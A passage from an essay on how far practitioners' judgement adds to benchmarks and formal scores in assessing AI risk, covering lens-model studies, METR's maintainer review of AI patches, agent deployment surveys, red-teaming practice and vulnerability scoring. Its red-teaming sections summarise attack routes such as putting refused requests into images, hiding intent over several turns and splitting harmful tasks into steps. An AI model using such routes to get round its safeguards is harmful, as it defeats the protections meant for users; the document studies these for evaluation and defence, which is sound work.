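The equation also explains Goldberg's result. A formula that imitates the judge has an accuracy of G × Re, because it is perfectly consistent but loses whatever C contributed. In the worked example that is 0.63, which equals the tester's own accuracy when her C is 0.3. Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of only 0.08, so their formulas gained more from consistency than they lost by leaving out C's contribution.

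### How large the hidden part usually is

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a 2007 working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. In the working paper, mean achievement was 0.55, with a mean G of 0.81, Rs of 0.80, Re of 0.79 and C of only 0.05. A formula imitating the judge would have reached 0.64 on average, so Goldberg's finding was not limited to his psychologists.

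The average C of 0.05, which would make people's added information negligible, is probably too low for judging practitioners. Many laboratory studies did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases. C was higher when people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when an experimenter supplied them (0.03). It was also higher in tasks with experts (0.17) than in tasks with novices (0.03). This is roughly what one would expect if experience helps people notice things that nobody has measured.

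Even so, adding a judgement with a C of 0.17 would raise Re only from 0.74, the average for the tasks with experts, to about 0.75. Because the gain depends on the square of C, a few people with a high C would improve the model much more than many people near the average, so it may be worth finding out who they are. The averages may also be biased, because Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann argue in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error.

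A positive C is also ambiguous. The judge may have seen something that the researchers never recorded, or she may have used the recorded cues in a non-linear way. In the second case, a more flexible formula could match her accuracy without any new information. This difference matters a great deal to AI developers because they can fit very flexible formulas.

### Swapping judgements between identical cases

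In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that avoids the problem. It checks whether experts' judgements carry information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from the recorded inputs. The test compares cases with identical inputs. If two releases have the same evaluation scores, no model working from those scores can tell them apart. A tester who is uneasy about one and relaxed about the other is either responding to something the scores leave out or varying at random.

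The analyst starts with a record of inputs, expert judgements and outcomes for many past cases, pairs up cases whose inputs are identical or as close as possible, and counts the experts' errors. Then the analyst tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the two judgements if it lands heads, and counts the errors again. The analyst repeats the tosses and the count perhaps a thousand times, starting from the original judgements each time. If the experts had no information beyond the recorded inputs, the shuffled judgements should do about as well as the real ones. If the real ones have fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled versions, luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

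Most pairs give the analyst no information, because a swap changes the number of errors only if the expert judged the two cases differently and their outcomes also differed.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The formal model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was discharged and then came back within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if none of these happened.

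On that measure the doctors were right 55 per cent of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60 per cent of the time and caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent. A rule that admitted only those with scores above 7 was right 79 per cent of the time, but it would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. Raw accuracy can be a bad guide when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as it often is with AI risks.

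The doctors looked better on the swap test than on accuracy. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, exchanging the two decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs, removed one in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffles did as well as the doctors. Although a simple rule could match or beat them on accuracy, the doctors knew something about these patients that the nine characteristics did not contain.

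The experts' extra knowledge may not have been tacit. The researchers mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score. A doctor can ask the patient about them, and a hospital could add them to the form. The test detects extra information without identifying it, so someone still has to interview the experts to find out whether they could have written it down.

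The test also assumes that when paired cases differ slightly, the experts are about equally likely to make any given judgement on either one. Otherwise the analyst may mistake a response to a small recorded difference for hidden knowledge. Close matches are hard to find when the formal model has many inputs, such as an AI model's scores on a hundred benchmarks. The analyst can then pair cases on the formal model's final output instead, but a positive result shows only that the experts add something to that particular model. Alur and colleagues also assume that the judgement itself does not change the outcome. Passing the test is necessary for people and a model to do better together, but the organisation must still find an effective way to combine them.

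### When the score itself is wrong

Emergency doctors can know things that a model leaves out. Human judgement may also help when a model's inputs are wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of administrative data items into one risk score, and its guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the highest-scoring cases. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this error to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong.

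The workers could, to a useful extent, tell when the tool's score was wrong. They were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was a mistaken estimate of the risk, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong and even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. This is reassuring, because people who work with automated advice often accept it too readily.

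The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not processed, and they could look up the family's records themselves. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses that the errors affected data on families' earlier contact with child welfare, and that the workers could find the correct information in the county's systems. Spotting a miscalculated score is also easier than improving on a correct one, so the study does not establish that the workers would have added much to a tool that worked correctly. The practical lesson for AI companies is to let the people who act on an evaluation score see the transcripts behind it. An engineer who sees only "98 per cent safe" cannot tell if the grading software counted blank answers as safe.

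### What AI risk work would have to record

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for practitioners' judgements about AI risk. It would need records that companies rarely have a reason to keep, but no new mathematics.

Testers would have to write down a judgement on every release or deployment, including the ones that worry nobody, before anyone knows how it will turn out. A probability is best, but "uneasy" or "not uneasy" will do. They should do this before seeing the formal model's output, because it may influence them. The company must also save that output at the time, because if it later reruns the releases through a better benchmark, it will be comparing the testers with a model that nobody had when they made their judgements.

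Measuring outcomes is the hardest part. Someone has to define in advance what counts as a failure, such as a withdrawal within 90 days or a security incident above a set severity. The people who look for failures should not know which releases worried the testers, or they will search those more thoroughly and find more. Acting on a warning may also prevent the failure it predicted, which makes the warning look mistaken. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because a different specialist decided on treatment after admission, and because the researchers could see whether discharged patients returned. A company could do something similar by sealing routine judgements until the outcomes are known, but it could hardly withhold a serious warning to protect the data.

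The records could also help testers improve their judgement. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people's judgement improved when they were told how the cues related to the outcome, but not measurably when they were told how each case had turned out. Most of these were laboratory tasks, so practitioners may differ. But a company with several years of records could show its testers which kinds of worry had tended to come true, which might teach them more than individual post-mortems.

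The test also needs many cases. With 100 pairs of patients, the hospital test found only six pairs in which a swap made any difference. Five favoured the doctors and one did not, which was suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard. An AI company that releases a major model every few months will not have 100 closely matched pairs of releases for decades. But it may well have thousands of security alerts, attempted attacks or customer deployments, and the test is much more realistic for judgements about those.

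Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough cases. Suppose each release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. After 100 releases, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no disaster has happened. If none has, every outcome in the record is the same, so no swap changes anything and the lens model has no variation to explain. If one disaster occurs, it yields at most one informative pair, which a tester would have an even chance of getting right by guessing.

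An assessor can instead score experts on more common events, such as near misses and minor incidents, or on questions with known answers. Using either substitute means assuming that people who are good at anticipating small failures are also good at anticipating enormous ones. That assumption needs separate evidence, because professionals are often skilled at one task but not at a similar one.

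## What deployment engineers and code maintainers see that benchmark scores miss

In software, enough AI work has been both reviewed by people and scored on benchmarks to compare the results. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project's code, and the project's maintainers merge it, reject it or ask for revisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has asked maintainers to make these decisions about AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark.

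The benchmark consists of 500 problem reports, or issues, from 12 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives the description of an issue and the code from before anyone fixed the problem, then writes a patch. Software tests whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything that already passed its tests. The model's score is the percentage of issues for which its patch passes every test. Deployment engineers, who put AI systems to work in real products, often know things that such a score doesn't capture. Designers lose some of that information when they choose the tasks, and more when they build the test environment, write the grader and average the results.

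### Clean tasks in a clean environment

Benchmark designers prefer tasks whose results a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this biases benchmarks towards clearly defined work and away from the messiness of real jobs. SWE-bench Verified includes an issue only if the project's maintainers merged a fix for it, so every task is one that somebody considered worth doing and managed to do. An engineer who takes requests from users also gets some that are vague, contradictory or based on a misunderstanding, and has to work out which are which. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability its name suggests. A score can accurately measure how well a model fixes clearly described bugs and still be weak evidence of how good it is at software engineering.

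Outside programming, a suitable benchmark often doesn't exist. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Fifteen evaluated their agents without any benchmark. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where collecting and labelling examples took months. One team's customers each had their own software tools and local ways of speaking, so no standard set of tasks would have suited them all.

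A test environment is usually simpler than a customer's. Five of the teams had to fit their agents into older systems whose security and compliance rules limited what the agents could do. Another common precaution is to give an agent the same permissions as the person using it, but the agent then inherits any access that the person should have lost after changing jobs. An engineer at the company may know about this leftover access, which a benchmark does not reproduce.

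Tests also tend to leave out users' habits. The idle-session bug in Claude Code is an example, since users stop for lunch but an automatic test doesn't pause unless someone programs it to. Somebody who had spent a week watching customers work might have suggested a test with a long pause. Such a test is easy to write once someone has thought of the pause, so the failure had as much to do with who helped plan the tests as with the limits of testing.

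On long tasks, success also depends on whether an agent recovers from its mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a single slip ruins the job, it will complete about 60 per cent of ten-step tasks and 36 per cent of twenty-step tasks. If it notices and repairs half of its slips, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises to about 78 per cent. A benchmark of short, separate tasks does not show this difference. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems were still poor at recovering from basic errors in long workflows in early 2026. An engineer who has read an agent's logs will also know whether it fails harmlessly, such as by stopping to ask for help, or carries on and overwrites a customer's files.

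### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Grading is the stage where researchers have best measured what gets lost. In a small 2025 comparison, METR staff reviewed one model's code for 18 difficult tasks. In the larger comparison, from March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the programming tool Sphinx, and one maintains another programming tool, pytest.

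The patches came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 30 patches that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 63, pass rates of roughly 32 and 66 per cent. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether they would merge it, and gave their main reason if they would not.

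METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, which METR treated as the best score anyone could expect. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. This reduced the average gap between the models' test pass rates and acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

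The maintainers' objections differed in seriousness. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the code, or passed without properly fixing the reported problem. A single score doesn't show these differences, either between patches or between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same, with 61 and 60 passing patches, yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 passing patches, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had a larger number of passing patches that, in the maintainers' view, didn't do what the issue required.

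The study establishes that maintainers respond to things the tests do not check, but this does not show that the maintainers were right and the tests wrong. Maintainers decide whether a project accepts code, so their judgment settles that question. Whether the code would cause trouble later is something they can only predict, and METR did not follow the patches to see what happened. The study therefore does not measure added information in the strict sense, which would require an outcome independent of both the maintainers' decisions and the tests.

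Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults and does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. But METR also made the comparison easier for the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would ordinarily ask a contributor to supply. The gap may make it a little less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools in a METR trial in early 2025.

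The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The models' test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to about 4 points with a standard error of 12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Whether the reviewers are simply fussy

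The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. Some of this may reflect changing standards or the age of the issues, and some is probably taste. A company that relied on one maintainer's verdict would be relying partly on that person's taste and mood. The study doesn't measure how often two reviewers would agree on the same patch, because the two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches between them.

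But fussiness does not explain most of the gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and they put about 85 per cent of the human patches at least four-fifths of the way there. When METR counted every patch that reached this mark as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they had with the automatic grader. If the maintainers had been rejecting good code over trivial details, this more lenient standard should have closed much of the gap.

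Benchmarks can also fail code that works. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. For example, a test might require the exact wording of the original programmer's error message, even though the issue never mentions it. The description, the merged code and the tests also came from long exchanges between people, and the model may see only part of what they agreed. Epoch AI estimates that between 5 and 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible.

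METR checked whether the tests rejected valid code by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of those issues. By their standards, the tests on this benchmark wrongly passed far more patches than they wrongly failed. The sample is small, though. People had also already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so a less carefully prepared benchmark could easily understate what models can do.

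A maintainer's advantage over the grader may also be temporary. If she rejects a patch because it duplicates an existing function, a programmer can add a check for duplicates. Many of the project's conventions are what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which nobody had written down for the model but somebody could. Complaints that code is clumsy or confusing are harder to turn into rules, but a developer could instead train a grader on thousands of maintainers' past decisions. That grader might even outperform the maintainers it imitates by being more consistent, as Goldberg's formulas outperformed his psychologists. It would still have to handle kinds of bad patches that no maintainer had rejected before.

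### How teams judge agents already in use

Most teams with agents in production rely on people to check the agents' work. Pan and colleagues conducted 20 interviews and a survey that drew 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or being piloted. Only 31 practitioners answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74 per cent had experts, operators or users check the agent's output, 52 per cent used another language model as a judge, and 42 per cent used fixed rules. Some used more than one method, including 39 per cent who combined a model's judgement with a person's.

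In two of the case studies, a language model rates its confidence in each answer and sends the doubtful ones to an expert. The experts also check a random sample of the answers that the model was confident about. Without that sample, they would not learn about errors in those answers, like a security analyst who never learns which of the alerts she dismissed were real.

Engineers also use what they know about an agent's weaknesses to limit what it can do. In the survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team lets its agent read the company's live systems and write bug reports, but not change anything. Another keeps older models running alongside new ones, because an upgrade can break a workflow that engineers had tailored to the old model's behaviour. That team has little reason to be reassured by a higher benchmark score, since the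 improvement may be in tasks its customers never ask for.

This evidence doesn't prove that the engineers' checks are good. Teams may use human reviewers because they have nothing else, and Pan and colleagues did not compare the failure rates of teams that used different methods. They found many participants through their own professional networks and studied systems that had reached users, so the sample contains few projects that failed because an engineer trusted an agent too much. Feedback can also be poor. The developers of an agent that prepares insurance approvals may discover a mistake only when it costs money or delays a patient's treatment.

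Practitioners can also overlook the same risks. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security, and often relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents secure. Yet 69 per cent of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. An engineer who has watched an agent give good answers for six months may still know nothing about how it would respond to an attacker.

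Several teams are gradually turning their reviewers' knowledge into benchmarks. They begin with a small set of questions and approved answers, collect examples of what users ask, and have experts review the additions. Each benchmark works well for one company's product but is hard to reuse because its tasks are so specific. It also needs constant upkeep, since users find new things to ask for.

### Measuring the models of late 2026

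The models in METR's maintainer study are now more than a year old, and many of the tests from that period are too easy for newer models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

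A set of tasks is saturated when models succeed at nearly all of them, so their scores no longer show which model is more capable. METR responded to saturation by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Both changes make the measurement depend more on human judgement. In the original suite, METR scored difficulty by how long human testers took. The times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so the measurement now relies partly on an expert's sense of how hard a job would be.

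Practitioners also score some of the open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Because these researchers design evaluations for a living, they are well placed to spot a bad one, but the result depends on their own standards. Some AI companies have likewise fallen back on staff surveys when tests saturate.

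Companies' internal records also point to a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarises the main results. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks related to running trained models. A research manager who knew only the overall average would delegate too little monitoring and too much programming to agents.

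Naam compares these internal results with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models in September, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would make the internal horizon about 12 minutes. Yet OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. This suggests that the time a person needs for a real task is a rather poor predictor of whether an agent can do it, and that something engineers would recognise as messiness matters a great deal.

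The ratios should be treated with some caution. Naam derives the long horizons from a general index of benchmark results, and METR did not measure them directly. Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible, in which case the agent's failure is weak evidence about its ability. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar result using a different method. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Benchmarks may therefore rank models in roughly the right order but overstate what any of them can do unsupervised.

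Benchmark scores that exaggerate AI systems' ability at real work can make a risk assessment too alarming or too relaxed, depending on the risk. They will overstate the danger that AI systems will soon run a research laboratory by themselves, but understate the danger that a hospital will install faulty code because it passed the tests. A maintainer's standards may not matter for misuse, since a criminal who asks a model for a program to break into a network only needs it to work once, even if the code is untidy and ignores a project's conventions.

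## What red-teamers and security staff find that standard tests miss

Red-teamers, like criminals, look for a single request that works, whereas a benchmark reports an average over many. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024, including both models and the applications built around them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work and five of the cases behind them.

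### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's testers start from the harm that a product might do. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it, pick out the worst plausible outcomes, and then work out how somebody could cause them. The same model's mistakes matter far more when it summarises patients' records in a hospital than when it helps novelists. Knowing a model's limits also saves time. If a small model cannot read text in an unusual encoding, nobody can use that encoding to slip instructions past its safeguards, so there is little point in testing that attack.

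In an invented example, an insurer wants to test a chatbot that can read customers' files. A skilled tester decides that the worst likely outcome is one customer learning another's medical history. She first asks ordinary questions to learn how the chatbot normally answers, then asks for something it should refuse. An instant refusal in stock words suggests that a separate filter blocked her request. A longer refusal that mentions details from a customer's file suggests that the model has already read that file. She would try something different next in each case. After an hour she may feel, without quite knowing why, that the chatbot is weaker on billing disputes than on direct questions about health, and spend the rest of the day testing it on billing disputes. A tester following a fixed list of prompts would have moved on to the next item after either refusal.

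A red-teamer must judge how serious each bad answer is. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after one harmful reply, a tester may not know how often the same prompt will produce it, why the prompt worked, or which similar prompts would work too. People may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful at all. Traditional security flaws are usually easier to reproduce and grade. When the team examined an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times, labelled the people in the pictures by hand, and counted the results.

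Two of Microsoft's cases involve weaknesses that a benchmark of typed questions would have missed. In one, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused typed requests for illegal material, but often complied when the testers put the request in an image. In the other, an application for processing video contained an outdated component, and a specially made video file could have given an attacker access to internal systems. This flaw was outside the AI model and of a well-known type, so testers had to examine the whole application to find it but needed no unusual intuition.

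The testers' imagination mattered more in a case about fraud. The team wondered whether a persuasive model could run a scam by itself, so they connected one to speech software that let it talk to a victim. Existing benchmarks are little help with a harm this new. The prototype showed that someone could build such a system, but not how many people would fall for it.

### What software can take over

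Microsoft's team considers fully manual testing impractical and relies heavily on its own software, PyRIT, to generate prompts, run known attacks and score the replies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people are still essential for deciding which risks matter, designing attacks on whole systems and defining new kinds of harm. They also think testing requires specialist knowledge, familiarity with other cultures and the emotional intelligence to judge how a distressed person might take a reply. In their experience, a language model can recognise hate speech well enough but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons.

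This is the considered opinion of practitioners, but they do not report how many weaknesses people and software each found, or how often their severity ratings differed. They were also surprised that the refusals of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, since the models' later training, including safety training, was only in English. An assessor who had relied on the testers' expectations would have been too pessimistic, at least about those three languages.

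The claim about emotional intelligence is especially hard to check, because testers seldom find out whether the replies that make them uncomfortable also harm users. Microsoft's team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests, with examples of acceptable and risky replies to people in distress. If the guidelines work, a less experienced tester, or perhaps a program, could make some of the assessments that now depend on tacit judgement.

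### How organisations narrow the search

Many red-teamers have less freedom than Microsoft's account suggests. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including in-house and outsourced testers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for under a year, so the interviews are better evidence about ordinary practice than about what the best testers can do.

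Eleven participants said red-teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage could mean expensive rework. One tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed an AI weather-forecasting system, and managers angrily ordered the team to stop. Another tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the defenders ought to win. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testing a finished product misses the original purpose of red-teaming, which was to question a plan from the outset, including, for an AI product, whether the problem needs AI at all. A company that tests late will probably hear more about faults it can patch than about faults in the basic design.

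Some managers had reduced red-teaming to something close to a benchmark. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a share of a keyword list, and their discussions did not go beyond it. Both organisations could truthfully say that people had red-teamed their systems, but those people were unlikely to notice dangers that the lists' compilers had not thought of.

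Familiarity with a system could also hinder testing. One participant thought that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for bugs along the same lines and became less creative. In another organisation, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any strategy already documented online, assuming that the engineers would have fixed it, so the testers were not supposed to check for those fixes.

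Of the 15 main interviewees, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. This is evidence that they distrusted the tools, but nobody compared what the tools found with what the testers found. One tester had a better experience with ChatGPT, which he discovered could rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many convincing ways. After adopting this method, his team began to lead exercises that the defenders had previously led. All of this comes from the participants' recollections, and Ren and colleagues did not follow the products to see which flaws the testers had missed.

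### Blind spots in the tests themselves

Practitioners also write the standard tests, so the tests can share their blind spots. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to make a language model misbehave. They recruited participants by looking for prominent datasets on public platforms. Twelve participants had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so most probably knew less about customers than a deployment engineer would.

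Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded that these practitioners' own notions of risk led them to overlook the context in which people use a model, the type of interaction and the needs of particular users. Twenty of the 22 thought of red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and aimed to cover as much of it as possible. A person can search this way without asking whether an insurance company or a school will use the model, even though context can determine what counts as harm. One participant, a foreigner in the country where he did his research, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home.

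Nineteen participants studied only exchanges of one prompt and one reply. But someone who hides their purpose over several turns can sometimes get what a model refuses when asked directly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English. Participants also tended to imagine a generic user, without considering whether a reply that is harmless to most adults might hurt a child or an older person. None had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science.

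Other people inherit these choices when they reuse a dataset. One participant, who built a dataset about stigmas, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Anyone who used the dataset in another country would inherit that decision. Participants who reused datasets rarely challenged the definitions of harm in them, although one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Some also used automatic classifiers to select prompts or grade replies, and so adopted the definitions of whoever had designed the classifier. Passing three benchmarks that all draw on the same older dataset is much weaker evidence than passing three independent ones.

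A large number of prompts can make a test seem broader than it is. One participant found that a dataset of more than 100 supposedly harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same few. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend designing tests around particular communities and having experts in the relevant field help define the harms.

### Adaptive testing and its limits

Defences that pass a fixed test can still fail when testers adapt to them. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeeded less often in 2025 than before, but still fairly often. People could get round even state-of-the-art safeguards, for example by breaking a harmful task into smaller steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that human experts and attack algorithms can both consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. These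 findings are a good reason to supplement fixed prompts with adaptive testing, but they do not establish that people are better at it than programs.

Adaptive tests are also harder to repeat. Bengio and colleagues note that the results can change with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. They also stress that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) suggested making such results more informative by also testing a version of the model without its safeguards. If a team cannot get anything harmful out of that version either, its failure with the guarded one is little evidence that the safeguards work.

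Red-teaming instructions can have a surprisingly large effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They measured how much such differences matter in an experiment with automated attackers. A language model adapted five sets of instructions, which organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human testers, to three areas of risk at three levels of detail. The attackers used each of the 45 resulting versions to generate 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in all. Another language model judged which attacks had succeeded.

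Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm, at 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent without definitions. The area of risk mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change of area multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, which would raise a 17 per cent success rate to about 20 per cent. A typical change of model multiplied the odds by about 1.31, which would raise the same rate to about 21 per cent. Someone who compares two red-team reports without seeing the instructions could therefore mistake a change of topic for a difference in safety.

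These estimates are rough because they come from only three areas of risk and five models. The instruction sets with examples or definitions also differed from the rest in other ways, which may explain some of the gaps. Human testers may depend less on exact wording than a program does, or they may vary more in how they interpret the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues hope others will study this with people.

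A specific weakness that a red team finds is usually stronger evidence than the team's overall success rate. If a chatbot reveals one customer's records to another, anyone can see the problem in the transcript, whatever instructions the tester had. But an assessor can interpret the success rate only if they know how the team worked.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Statistics clearly do better than rules devised by experts at helping security staff decide which vulnerabilities, or security flaws, to fix first. Staff have to choose because researchers and software companies report far more flaws than most organisations can fix promptly. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on questions a security expert would naturally ask, such as how complicated an attack would be, what access the attacker would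 need and how much damage could follow. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compares the two using records in which attackers exploit around 12,000 different vulnerabilities a month. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 would fix about three-quarters of the exploited ones, but only about 6 per cent of its fixes would be for flaws that attackers were using. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019), which presented the original version of EPSS, gave a similar figure of 5 to 7 per cent.

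Infosecurity Europe's *How Organisations Can Benefit from Integrating EPSS v4* reports that researchers at the company Empirical Security found EPSS v4 covers about as many exploited flaws as CVSS with less than an eighth of the effort. An organisation using CVSS would therefore make about 12,500 fixes to deal with 750 exploited flaws, while one using EPSS would make fewer than 1,600. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version for 15 June 2026 and described it as a 23 per cent improvement on the fourth.

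Empirical Security's team helped to create EPSS, so these figures come from people with a stake in it. The figures are also a little unfair to CVSS because, as Empirical Security's *EPSS* acknowledges, the CVSS documentation says that the score measures technical severity, not the chance of exploitation. But many practitioners intuitively expect the two to go together, so they have spent a great deal of effort on flaws that nobody was attacking. Xavier Mertens, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center in 2026, gives the example of a flaw that scores 9.8 but lies dormant in obscure software. In practice it is less dangerous than one that scores 6.5 and that criminals are using in ransomware attacks.

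This comparison is between two formal models, since experts reasoned out the CVSS formula and a computer fitted the other to what attackers did. It therefore doesn't test hunches against a formula. The task also suits statistics unusually well, because attackers target thousands of flaws each month and the outcome of each prediction is known within 30 days. But Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence even on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging AI risks, so it would be hard to fit such a model to, say, the harm that chatbots do to people in distress.

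An organisation with a good formula still needs people who know its own systems. EPSS gives each flaw the same score for everybody, but an engineer may know that the vulnerable server holds the company's payroll records, or that it has no connection to the outside world. These facts are "broken legs" of the sort Meehl described, and a colleague can check them. EPSS's training data also include only detected attacks, so it may underestimate the risk from a flaw that a spy uses once against a single target.

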